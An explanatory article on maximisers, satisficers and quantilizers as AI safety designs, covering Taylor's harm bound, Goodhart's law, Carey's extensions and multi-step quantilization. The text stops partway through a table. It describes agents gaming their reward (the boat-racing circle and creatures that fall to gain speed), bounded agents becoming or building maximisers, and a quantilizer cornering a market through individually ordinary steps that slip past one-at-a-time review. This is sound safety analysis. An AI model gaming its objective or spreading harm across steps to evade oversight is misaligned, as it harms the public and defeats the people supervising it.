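# Satisficers and quantilizers: are bounded AI agents safe when they compete with maximisers?

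## Maximisers, satisficers and quantilizers

Economists and AI safety researchers use three idealised agents, called maximisers, satisficers and quantilizers, to compare ways of pursuing a goal. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average score across possible outcomes. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set level, called its aspiration level. A quantilizer picks an action at random from the better-scoring part of a set of ordinary actions. Satisficers and quantilizers are the two main forms of bounded optimisation, which covers any design that deliberately stops short of the best-scoring action.

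Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, developed the idea of the satisficer in the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a design for powerful AI systems. She worried that designers can rarely write down everything they care about. They give an agent a proxy utility (U), which only approximates what they want, and an agent that maximises U may do things that nobody wanted. Researchers still dispute how much protection a bounded design gives, especially when the bounded agent shares its environment with maximisers.

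### How the three agents choose

Taylor's abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose such an agent has five possible plans. In the invented figures below, profits are in thousands of dollars, good and bad years are equally likely, and a plan's expected utility is its average profit.

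| Plan | Probability that a human trader picks it (γ) | Profit in a good year | Profit in a bad year | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account | 30% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Index fund | 40% | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Carefully researched portfolio | 20% | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| Daily trading on borrowed money | 9.9% | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Rigging the market | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The second column gives the base distribution (γ), which is the probability that a trusted source, here ordinary human traders, would take each action. The table has no column for the harm that a rigged market does to everyone else, because nobody included it in the proxy utility. This kind of harm is called the cost (c) of an action.

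The maximiser rigs the market because a score of 100 beats a score of 12. Only one trader in a thousand would do this, but that doesn't affect the maximiser's choice.

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 8 finds three plans acceptable: the researched portfolio, the borrowed money and the rigging. The definition of a satisficer does not determine which of them it chooses. If it works down the table and stops at the first acceptable plan, it chooses the researched portfolio, but it would rig the market if it examined that plan first. Whenever any option meets a satisficer's aspiration level, the option a maximiser would choose meets it too.

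The quantilizer also needs a number, q, the fraction of the base distribution from which it draws. It starts at the best-scoring plan and works downwards until it has covered that fraction of the traders' probability, then picks at random from that part, in the traders' own proportions. With q at 0.2, it covers all the probability of rigging (0.1 percentage points), all that of borrowed money (9.9 points) and half that of the researched portfolio (10 points). It therefore rigs the market with probability 0.5%, trades on borrowed money with probability 49.5% and otherwise buys the researched portfolio. A smaller q means stronger optimisation. At 0.01 the chance of rigging is 10%, and at 0.001 the quantilizer rigs every time, as the maximiser does. With q at 1, it imitates the traders.

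MIRI describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, and presents quantilization as a way of making satisficing precise. But whether a satisficer chooses a dangerous plan depends on its aspiration level and the order in which it searches, while for a quantilizer it depends on how rarely the plan occurs in the trusted base distribution. Taylor used this fact to prove that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

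### Simon's reasons for satisficing

The "economic man" of the textbooks has a complete and consistent set of preferences and can always work out which option ranks highest. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) set out to replace him with an agent whose information and computing power match those of real organisms. Simon was not thinking about dangerous plans. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) sorts the limits he had in mind into incomplete knowledge of the alternatives and their outcomes, difficulty in processing complex information, and shortage of time. A chess player faces all three. Nobody can follow every line of play to its end, so the player looks for a good move rather than the best one.

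Such a player stops once an option reaches its aspiration level. Simon defined this level as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory", as quoted in the introduction to Competition Policy International's reprint of the article. In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable, more as very satisfactory and less as unsatisfactory. An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, even though both are very satisfactory. But offers for a house usually arrive one at a time, so a seller who turns down $16,000 has to wait for another offer without knowing how much it will be. The aspiration level can also change. A car dealer may start with a price in the middle of the range for similar cars and cut it by a few per cent whenever the car has stood unsold for some weeks.

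Simon complained in his Nobel lecture that the economists Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman had placed such descriptive theories of the firm outside economics.

Simon's satisficer stops at a good enough option because it cannot search further or because doing so would take too much effort. A faster computer and better information would therefore weaken its reasons for stopping. In AI safety, by contrast, the agent may easily be able to find the highest-scoring plan, but its designers don't want it to act on that plan. A satisficer built for safety must still settle for a good enough plan when it has computing power to spare, and Simon's argument doesn't explain why it would.

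### Goodhart's law

The safety motive rests on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to come apart from its target when someone optimises it hard. The name comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers lean on them for control. For an everyday case, take a basketball coach who recruits by height. Height and skill do go together, so the rule works, up to a point. It can fail in several ways, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four:

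- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so the tallest recruits play less well than the general trend led the coach to expect.
- Extremal: at extreme values the old relationship may no longer hold, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: raising the measure does nothing for the goal if the link between them was not causal in the right way, as the coach will discover on issuing the team with thick-soled shoes.
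- Adversarial: other agents with aims of their own exploit the measure, as when candidates lie about their height.

Only some of these give a reason to stop short of the maximum. In the simplest regressional model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores 4 points above average on the measure can be expected to be 2 points above average on the goal. That is less than the coach hoped for, but more than can be expected from any lower-scoring candidate, so picking the top score is still the right policy.

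*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces quantilizers specifically for extremal cases. According to the paper, typical actions stay in the region where people observed the proxy working, and optimising too hard takes the agent out of it. The proxy can also fail without warning, since weak optimisation may never reach the region where it fails. In the paper's rough ordering, the regressional form appears first as optimisation gets stronger, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial forms, so a system that has overcome the early forms may still meet the later ones.

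*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails, where rare but enormous errors occur, make the law more likely to apply. The stock-market table has a tail like this, since four of the scores are tolerable guides to what the owner wants and the fifth is wildly wrong. Bounded optimisation is most useful in such conditions. Where the errors are small everywhere, a bounded agent gives up score for little benefit.

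This is a practical problem in machine learning, where developers often train a language model against a reward model, which scores answers roughly as people would. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical causal case. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper does not measure the adversarial form, on the ground that its models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warns that its results may not hold for stronger ones.

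### Two formal satisficers

"Accept anything good enough" has two mathematical versions, which lead to very different agents. A threshold satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility is at least the aspiration level, L. A capped satisficer counts any outcome whose utility U is above L as worth exactly L, then takes the action with the highest expected value of min(U, L).

If L is 8, the threshold satisficer can stop at the researched portfolio in the table, whose expected utility is 9. The capped satisficer counts the portfolio's good year as 8 and its bad year as 4, an average of 6. Calculated the same way, the index fund is worth 5, the borrowed money 4 and the savings account 2. Rigging the market is worth the full 8 in both good and bad years, so the capped satisficer chooses it. The cap removes any gain from profits above 8, but the agent still gains by making 8 more certain.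 It pursues that certainty as hard as any maximiser would, because it is a maximiser with a capped utility function.

Economists' formal versions of Simon's satisficing can turn out to be forms of maximisation. Li and colleagues represent satisficing by a utility that is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so the expected utility of an option is the probability that it clears the threshold. They let utility differ from these values by up to a tolerance ε, and show that the threshold is still unique if ε is below one half, because utility between two different thresholds would have to be within ε of both 0 and 1. They also prove that their rule for comparing options is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a utility function of this shape. An agent that follows this rule in the stock-market example also rigs the market, since no other plan clears 8 in a bad year.

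Diminishing marginal utility, where each further gain is worth less than the last, is a softer alternative to the cap. In reply to a reader's comment at Forethought, a research organisation, one proponent of AI agents that are risk-averse in this way pointed out that their design is compatible with maximising expected utility, and said that training a quantilizer is an open problem.

An objection to one kind of satisficer may not apply to the other. A threshold satisficer has no reason to seek out or avoid an extreme plan, but a capped satisficer has a reason to seek one out whenever it would make success more certain.

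### What "safe under competition" asks

A claim that bounded agents are safe in competition with maximisers may be an answer to any of four questions:

1. Is the harm from the agent's own actions limited?
2. Does the agent stay bounded?
3. Does the limit hold when others act against it?
4. Does the agent survive beside maximisers?

The answers can differ. A trading quantilizer might almost never rig the market but steadily lose clients to a firm whose maximiser does. The market would then crash despite the quantilizer's excellent safety record.

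Taylor holds that the expected harm from a quantilizer's own actions has a provable limit, but MIRI acknowledged when announcing her work that much depends on the choice of γ and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilization*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that many agents that optimise less than maximisers also tend to seek power.

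Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argued that a satisficer may not stay bounded, because building a maximiser, or becoming one, can be a very good way to reach an aspiration level. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if that step is bizarre under γ. Demski and Garrabrant are less hopeful, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own procedure when it improves itself or builds new agents.

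Researchers have not formed settled camps on the third question. The reason to ask it comes from Manheim and Garrabrant. In one of their models, an agent sees which measure a regulator will use, then arranges for the high-scoring options to serve its own ends. A quantilizer also selects by a measure that others may learn, so it might be manipulated in the same way.

Friedman gave the best-known form of the selection argument, that competition removes firms that do not behave as if they maximised their returns. Not every model of competition supports this argument. The economist Huw Dixon analysed markets with two rival firms each, in which a firm changes course only when it earns less than the average profit in the economy. He found that these satisficing firms generally end up with the collusive profit, the most that the two could earn together.

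## The case for quantilizers: a provable limit on expected harm

The designer of Taylor's stock-market agent could add a penalty for crashes to its proxy utility, but this would cover only a harm that somebody had foreseen, and a powerful agent may search through plans that nobody has considered. Taylor therefore took the flawed proxy as given and asked how hard an agent could optimise it before the omissions became dangerous. Her answer relies on the fact that human traders buy and sell shares every day and seldom crash the market. Whatever the proxy leaves out, the plans they normally choose do little harm on average, so an agent that stays close enough to those plans should not do much more.

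In MIRI's example, an AI system with the goal of curing cancer might lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. This plan could score well on the proxy, but hardly any doctor would propose it. A quantilizer whose base distribution comes from doctors' behaviour would therefore rarely choose it, even if the designer hadn't foreseen or forbidden it.

Maximising agents have already found shortcuts of this kind on a small scale. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. A boat-racing agent drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve a way of walking grew large legs and fell over, because falling gave them a high velocity.

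### Deriving the limit

Q(a) is the probability that a quantilizer chooses action a, and γ(a) is the probability that the base distribution assigns to a. The proof has three steps.

1. The quantilizer draws from the top-scoring part of the base distribution, which holds a fraction q of the total probability. Its own probabilities must add up to 1, so it scales up everything in that part by 1/q. An action wholly inside the part has Q(a) = γ(a)/q. An action that straddles the boundary has less than this, and an action below the boundary has none. So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.
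2. Take any cost c that is never negative, and multiply both sides by it: Q(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q. A negative cost would reverse the inequality, which is why Taylor's setting excludes one.
3. Add up over all the actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side becomes 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution.

A quantilizer with q at 0.1 therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the people whose actions it draws on, and one with q at 0.01 causes at most 100 times. The limit does not depend on what the harm is, so it covers harms that the designers never imagined. It does not depend on the proxy either, and would hold even if the proxy ranked the actions in the worst possible order.

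The limit also applies to the probability of a disaster. If we assign a harm of 1 to every disastrous action and 0 to every other action, the expected harm equals the probability of a disaster. If ordinary people would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would cause one at most one time in 10,000.

In the stock-market example, the quantilizer with q = 0.2 rigs the market exactly five times as often as the human traders do. If rigging is the only harmful plan, the quantilizer's expected harm is also five times that of the traders, which is the theorem's upper bound.

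A larger example shows how the limit changes with q. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution, each with a different whole-number score from 1 to 1,000. The two top-scoring plans each cause 500 units of hidden harm, and the others cause none. A plan drawn from the base distribution has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being one of the harmful ones, so its expected harm is 1 unit.

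| Agent | Plans it draws from | Average score | Expected cost | Limit on expected cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | All 1,000 | 500.5 | 1 | 1 | 499.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Top 100 | 950.5 | 10 | 10 | 940.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Top 10 | 995.5 | 100 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximiser (q = 0.001) | Top 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The maximiser scores 49.5 points more than the quantilizer with q at 0.1, but its hidden harm is greater by 490. When that harm is subtracted from its score, the maximiser does hardly better than an agent that picks plans at random. The quantilizer gets most of the available score while its expected harm is small.

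This example is a worst case because both harmful plans are at the top of the ranking. If they were at the bottom, neither quantilizer would ever choose them. If they were ranked at random, even the maximiser's expected harm would be only 1, since its single plan would be harmful with probability 2 in 1,000. The theorem is useful to a designer who fears that high scores and hidden harm go together, as they do under Goodhart's law, but can't tell which plans are harmful.

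The limit applies to a single decision. An agent that quantilizes each of many decisions separately can exceed it when the harm comes from the combination of its choices.

### Why no other strategy does better

An agent could keep its expected harm low in other ways, such as by imitating people exactly or doing nothing. Taylor's second theorem is that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all strategies whose expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, however harmful each action turns out to be.

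The proof first shows that every such strategy must obey the same cap as the quantilizer, which is that no action a may have a probability above γ(a)/q. In the example of 1,000 plans with q at 0.1, each plan has a base probability of 0.1%, so the cap is 1%. Suppose a strategy chooses one plan with probability 2%, and that plan does 1,000 units of harm while the others do none. The expected harm is 1 under the base distribution, so the limit is 10, but the strategy's expected harm is 20. Any strategy that exceeds the cap on some action breaks the limit in the same way if all the harm comes from that action.

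The quantilizer is the best strategy under this cap. It gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap permits, then does the same for the next one, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other distribution would give some probability to a worse action while a better one was still below its cap, so moving probability from the worse to the better would raise expected utility.

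The cap is zero for actions that the base distribution never takes, and Carey shows that a strategy that gives them any probability has no limit on its expected harm. This rules out some designs that seem cautious, such as an agent that chooses the single action with the best weighted sum of two scores, one for the proxy and one for resemblance to what people do. If the actions form a continuum, like the exact angle of a robot's joint, any single angle has probability zero under the base distribution. The agent's chosen angle may then do unlimited hidden harm, however heavily the designer weights resemblance. A quantilizer avoids the problem by spreading its choice over a range of angles.

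The two theorems can also be read as the solution to a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent first chooses the probability of taking each action. An imaginary adversary who knows these probabilities then chooses the cost of each action. No cost may be negative, and the average cost under the base distribution may not exceed a budget, k. The agent's payoff is its expected utility minus its expected cost.

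The adversary's best reply is to spend the whole budget on the action whose probability the agent has raised most, relative to the base distribution. If the agent has made that action t times as likely, it loses kt. For any given t, the agent gets the most utility by quantilizing with q equal to 1/t. Its best guaranteed result is therefore the highest value, over all q, of

expected utility of the quantilizer − k/q.

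If this value is negative for every q, the agent should do nothing, assuming inaction is harmless and counts as zero. The adversary is only a way of describing the worst-case placement of hidden costs, not a rival in the environment who watches the agent and rearranges its options.

### When the proxy leaves out benefits as well as harms

Taylor's cost is never negative, so her proxy can overrate an action but never underrate it. Carey relaxes this assumption. He splits what the designer wants into the proxy and an unmodelled part, which may be good or bad, and assumes that human demonstrations of the task supply the base distribution. The demonstrations don't have to be perfect, but the unmodelled part must average at least −k under them. Carey reasons that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations convey it.

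Suppose first that the unmodelled part has an upper limit, b, but no lower limit. In Taylor's setting, b is 0. It is also 0 in Carey's pinball task, where the proxy is the game's score and the unmodelled part is a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The best an agent can do is avoid the penalty.

The guarantee for any b follows from Taylor's. Measure how far each action falls short of b. This shortfall is never negative, so it counts as a cost, and its average under the demonstrations is at most b + k. For a quantilizer it is then at most (b + k)/q. Subtracting this from b shows that the unmodelled part can cost a quantilizer, on average, at most

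(k + (1 − q)b)/q.

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the worst expected loss is 10 if b = 0, 19 if b = 1 and 910 if b = 100. The possibility of large hidden benefits weakens the guarantee because they can offset large harms in the demonstrations, leaving a tolerable average.

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when the actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, leaving home five minutes late might prevent or cause a disaster through a long chain of accidents. People can't foresee such effects, so the good and the bad roughly cancel over many choices. A quantilizer changes how often each action occurs, so it may keep most of the harm while losing the benefit that offset it.

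Now suppose that the unmodelled part of an action's value can't fall below −b but has no upper limit. Quantilizing is then the wrong policy. An adversary can put the full loss b on everything the quantilizer does, and keep the average of the demonstrations acceptable by putting hidden benefits on the low-scoring actions that the quantilizer never takes. A maximiser can't lose more than b either, and it has a higher score. The better policy is therefore either to maximise, which guarantees the top score minus b, or to imitate, which guarantees the average score of the demonstrations minus k.

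Carey's theorem is slightly too strong as printed. It states that no strategy can guarantee more than either of these two amounts, but when they differ, one of the two policies already guarantees the larger. The proof shows that in the worst case any strategy gets at most a weighted average of the two. That average can't exceed the larger amount, which is enough for the case against quantilizing.

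If the unmodelled part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. An adversary can assign an enormous loss to the first action and enough benefit to the second to keep the demonstrators' average the same, making the strategy's expected loss as large as the adversary likes. This applies even to a quantilizer with q at 0.99.

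The table below applies the three assumptions to the 1,000 plans, with k = 1 and the hidden costs now unknown. Each figure is the expected result the agent can guarantee.

| Limits on the unmodelled part | Imitator | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0, no lower limit | 499.5 | 940.5 | 0 |
| Never below −500, no upper limit | 499.5 | 450.5 | 500 |
| No limit in either direction | 499.5 | None | None |

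The theoretical case for quantilizers thus depends on which row describes the task. The second row has little to do with the fear behind Taylor's proposal, which is that a powerful AI system might do damage without any obvious limit. The third fairly describes an agent with wide freedom to act in the world, whose choices could have large and distant consequences of both kinds. Taylor's row fits narrower jobs that people already do nearly well enough, where the agent needs to be only somewhat better. It also requires that the designers have put everything important into either the proxy or the demonstrations, and that ordinary behaviour does not produce rare, enormous benefits that the agent would make rarer. Carey concludes that quantilization has useful theoretical guarantees only when the unmodelled part has an upper limit, though it may help more widely in practice.

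### Where the base distribution comes from

The theorem limits a quantilizer's expected harm only relative to that of its base distribution, which may itself be unsafe. In the stock-market example, one in a thousand human traders rigs the market. If rigging it does $10 million of harm to the public, the traders cause an average of $10,000 of harm each. A quantilizer with q at 0.2 causes an average of $50,000 of harm and earns $10,940, so nobody should switch it on even though it respects the limit.

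The obvious source for a base distribution is a record of what people do, but a record contains only a sample of human behaviour, so a designer has to use a model to estimate the probabilities of other plans. Carey notes that a quantilizer trained this way only approximates the ideal one and may do worse than the theorem permits. If the model makes some harmful plan 10 times as likely as it is among people, the limit on expected harm rises from 1/q to 10/q times the expected harm of human behaviour. If the model gives a small probability to a harmful plan that no person would ever choose, the limit still holds relative to the model, but there is no limit relative to real people.

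A very accurate model creates the opposite problem. It might predict that a person in a particular situation will almost certainly do one thing, so the base distribution puts almost all its probability on that action and a quantilizer with a moderate q will take it. The designer could try to fix this by varying the circumstances, asking what the person would do if the options came in a different order, the room were slightly warmer, or a random word had just come to mind, and collecting the answers into a distribution. Most of these variations are harmless, but some affect how good an action is, as a change in temperature does when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

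Generative models, which learn to produce outputs like those in their training data, are a more convenient source because they give a probability to every output. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, found little advantage in this option. He argued that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the generative model underneath to the extent that it is more powerful, and that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for what it gains.

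Taylor's theorem is consistent with Jermyn's first point, because it doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer is as safe as its base distribution. But it shows that power and danger need not grow in proportion. Among the 1,000 plans, moving from imitation to a q of 0.1 raises the average score by 450 and the expected harm by 9, while lowering q further to 0.01 adds only 45 to the score and 90 to the expected harm. Whether quantilizing is worthwhile depends on how much better the top tenth of ordinary outputs is than the average output, which varies by task.

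The amount of computation required is a more serious objection. The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw many actions from the base distribution, score them all, and choose at random among the best. To choose from the top thousandth, the agent has to draw at least about 1,000 actions for every decision, and for a q of one in a billion the method is impractical. The agent would have to search for good actions directly, and there is no known efficient, general way to do this while keeping every action's probability within the cap.

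The game against the adversary suggests an approximation. A designer could train two systems together, one that chooses actions and another that searches for a cost function on which those actions do much worse than ordinary ones. Training would push the first system away from any action it takes unusually often. Taylor's limit covers every possible cost function, but this version would cover only those the second system can learn to find. The second system may miss harms that the designers also failed to anticipate.

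The base distribution limits the good a quantilizer can do as well as the harm. If people would hit on a certain plan once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q at 0.001 chooses it at most once in a million times, whether the plan would cure cancer or cause a catastrophe. MIRI mentions a variant by Taylor, targeted-impact quantilization, that is meant to allow more of the benefit. It requires the agent to have a low impact only within a domain that the designer specifies. The protection doesn't extend beyond that domain, so the designer again has to foresee, in part, where harm could occur.

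### How to choose q

A designer who knows k, the average hidden harm of ordinary behaviour, can use the formula from the game to set q. The table below does this for the five stock-market plans, measuring both harm and profit in dollars.

| Average hidden harm (k) | Best q | Expected profit | Worst expected harm (k/q) | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.001 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
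| $100 | 0.1 | $12,880 | $1,000 | $11,880 |
| $500 | 0.3 | $10,293 | $1,667 | $8,627 |
| $2,000 | 0.7 | $7,840 | $2,857 | $4,983 |
| $5,000 | 1 | $6,088 | $5,000 | $1,088 |

As the hidden harm grows, the best policy moves closer to simply imitating the human traders. If the harm exceeds $6,088, the traders' average profit, no quantilizer can guarantee a positive result and the agent should not trade.

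At the other end, the rule is very sensitive to k. With k at $100, the agent draws from the top tenth of plans and rigs the market 1% of the time, but with k at $50 it rigs the market every time. The arithmetic is correct. If ordinary plans do only $50 of harm on average and one in a thousand rigs the market, then rigging can do at most $50,000 of harm, which is less than the profit it brings. But k measures harm that the designers failed to model, so they can't observe it directly, and an estimate of half the true value could lead an otherwise cautious agent to rig the market.

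A designer who doesn't trust any estimate of k can choose a larger q than the formula recommends. Whatever k is, the agent's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. The larger q lowers the agent's expected score. If all the plans score about the same, this loss is close to zero and imitation is the sensible choice, since departing from it adds risk without reward. Quantilizing is most attractive when people fairly often choose plans that do much better than the average.

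### When every high-scoring action is costly

Armstrong made a more basic objection, using diagrams that plot each possible action by its proxy score and hidden cost. In the favourable diagram, most actions have low scores and low costs. A smaller group has higher scores but still low costs, and a very thin tail has the highest scores and enormous costs. A quantilizer does well if its top fraction includes the middle group and only a little of the tail.

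If q is too large, the agent draws mostly from mediocre actions and achieves little. If q is too small, it draws only from the very harmful actions in the tail. In a further diagram, there is no middle group and the only high-scoring actions are very harmful, so no value of q can produce an agent that both scores highly and does little harm.

If the top 100 of the 1,000 plans, and not just the top two, each have a hidden harm of 500, the expected harm of the base distribution is 50. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 always picks one of these harmful plans, so its expected harm is 500, exactly at the limit. Its average score is 950.5, which leaves 450.5 after subtracting the harm. The imitator also ends up with 450.5. The maximiser ends up with 500, more than either, because it causes the same harm as the quantilizer but has a higher score.

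Taylor's theorem holds in this example, since the harm is within 10 times that of the base distribution. The quantilizer does badly because ordinary behaviour was already harmful and q was too small to allow for that. A designer who knew that k was 50 could have used the formula to find a q of about 0.32, which leaves 684 after subtracting the harm. So Armstrong's cases with a badly chosen q raise the question of how anyone would know k. The diagram without a middle group is a different problem. Armstrong commented that it mainly shows that the designers have chosen a terrible proxy.

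He also suggested two remedies. One is to change the cut-off so that the agent picks among actions that score within some percentage of the maximum. This makes the agent less likely to settle for mediocre actions, but more likely to draw only from the harmful tail. Taylor's limit also no longer holds, because the actions near the maximum may be arbitrarily rare under the base distribution.

The other remedy is to arrange the task so that good, safe plans exist. Armstrong's example is an agent that has to make one paperclip. Its utility is capped at one clip, and the designers leave some steel and simple machinery within its reach. People can see how to make a paperclip with these, so at least one safe plan has a high score, and many slightly different plans are probably just as safe. A quantilizer should then have many good actions to draw from. This depends on people being right that the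 safe plan would work, which is easier to judge for a paperclip than for a cure for cancer.

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor asked why quantilizers don't exclude the highest-scoring actions, where the danger may be greatest. Taylor assumes that an adversary may assign the harm to any action, so a designer who knows only the average harm has no reason to suspect the best-scoring action more than the tenth best. Excluding it would lose utility without improving the guarantee. A designer may instead have grounds to think that the proxy gets rapidly worse as scores rise, and under some assumptions of that kind the best strategy does exclude the highest-scoring actions.

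### Whether a quantilizer is only a maximiser with a short message

In 2021 another contributor to LessWrong, writing as itaibn0, argued that quantilizers add nothing to the older idea of restricting how much an AI system can output. itaibn0 claimed that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximiser that must describe its strategy in at most log2(1/q) bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. A q of one in a thousand corresponds to about 10 bits and a q of one in a million to about 20.

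The argument runs in both directions. Consider the best strategy that n bits can describe. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) descriptions of that length or shorter, so if all of them are equally likely, this strategy has a probability of at least 1/2^(n+1). A quantilizer with q set to that value will choose it or one that scores equally well. For the other direction, consider a numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the whole space. About one in 2^n of them will fall in the top 1/2^n, so the first such strategy probably appears within a few times 2^n entries, and its number takes only slightly more than n bits to write. A maximiser that can send this many bits to an environment that can generate the list can therefore do at least as well as that strategy. itaibn0 judged the quantilizer a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI system's inputs and outputs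 and were not satisfied with the idea.

The equivalence concerns how well the two agents do on their goal. They can still differ in the harm that the goal leaves out, which is the subject of Taylor's theorem. A quantilizer with human actions as its base distribution is at most 1/q times as likely as people are to take any given action. A maximiser with 10 bits has no such restriction. If some 10-bit message would start a dangerous program that no person would run, and the program scores well, the maximiser sends that message. The argument for equivalence avoids this problem by assuming that short descriptions make up a reasonable share of the base distribution, which is plausible for random strings of bits but much less so for a record of what traders or doctors do.

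The comparison is still a useful measure of how much optimisation a given q permits. Each halving of q adds one bit of selection and doubles the limit on expected harm. Thirty bits, fewer than a five-letter word takes up in ordinary computer text, correspond to a q of about one in a billion and a limit of about a billion times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. A designer who needs that much selection to get a useful result still has Taylor's guarantee, but it would offer real protection only if ordinary behaviour were almost perfectly harmless.

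## The limit over many decisions and in trained systems

An AI system that trades every working day makes about 250 choices a year and can apply selection to each one. Nine choices with q at 0.1 apply about 30 bits of selection in total, the same as one choice with q at one in a billion. Whether the expected harm can also grow a billionfold depends on how the harm arises.

### When harms add up and when they multiply

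Taylor examined the mildest case, in which the agent plays a series of separate games. Utilities and costs add up across the games, and nothing the agent does in one game affects the next, so the one-decision limit applies to each game. If human traders cause an average of $10 of harm a day, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 causes at most $100 a day on average. Over five days the figures are $50 and $500, so the factor is still 10.

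The factor can be much larger if the harm depends on the whole sequence of choices. Suppose the agent makes n decisions, a1 to an, and quantilizes each one separately. At every step, whatever has happened before, its probability of taking an action is at most 1/q times the base probability. Multiplying the n inequalities together gives

Q(a1, …, an) ≤ γ(a1, …, an) / q^n.

The rest of the proof is the same as for one decision, with sequences in place of actions. Over n decisions, the agent's expected harm is at most (1/q)^n times that of the base distribution, or 100,000 times for q = 0.1 and n = 5.

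An agent can reach this limit without doing anything unusual on any single day. Suppose a human trader buys shares in a small company on one day in ten, independently of other days, and buying on all five trading days of a week would corner the market. The human would do this by chance in one week out of 100,000. If buying the shares is always the top-scoring tenth of the day's ordinary options, the quantilizer buys every day and corners the market every week. A supervisor who reviewed its decisions one at a time would see only purchases that people make regularly.

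In an intermediate case, where each harm comes from a pair of decisions, such as buying shares on one day and spreading a rumour about them on another, the factor is at most 1/q², or 100. So designers need to know how many of the agent's decisions can combine to cause harm, which is hard to judge for harms they have not foreseen.

### Choosing the whole course of action at once

One remedy is to treat the week as a single decision. The agent ranks five-day courses of action by total expected utility and draws one from the top tenth of what traders do in a week. The factor is then 10 again, so the agent corners the market in at most one week out of 10,000.

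The agent can now select much less strongly. To keep the same overall limit over five days while quantilizing each day separately, it would need a daily q of about 0.63, since 0.63 to the fifth power is about 0.1. Over a year of 250 trading days, the daily q would have to be about 0.99, and the agent would hardly differ from the traders it imitates. Drawing a whole year's course of action at once uses the same limit better, because the agent can favour courses that do well on the few days that matter most.

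But a trader can't fix a year of trades in advance, because the right trade depends on the news. The agent would have to draw a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, and predict how each policy would turn out. It must also keep to the policy it draws. If it draws again every morning from the top tenth of ways to continue, each new draw can multiply the limit by another 10.

### Quantilizing in a Markov decision process

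Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, found a way to quantilize policies when the problem has the added structure of a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing situation. The model has a finite set of states and actions, a reward for each state, and a probability of moving to each possible next state that depends only on the current state and action. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

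Kosoy replaces Taylor's unknown cost with an unknown, non-negative penalty on each state. People who follow their usual policy incur an average penalty of at most k. The average weights each state by the share of time they spend in it, with later time discounted in the same way as later rewards.

The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result, as in the game against an adversary for a single decision. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose share of time the agent has raised by the largest factor. The agent should therefore maximise

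average reward − k × (largest ratio of the agent's share of time in a state to people's share).

The logarithm of this largest ratio is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It serves the same purpose as the top fraction q in a single decision.

Suppose factory workers divide their time between a storeroom, a workshop and a furnace, where the rewards are 1, 5 and 10. A robot could follow a policy of spending more time at the furnace.

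| | Storeroom | Workshop | Furnace | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guarantee if k = 1 | Guarantee if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
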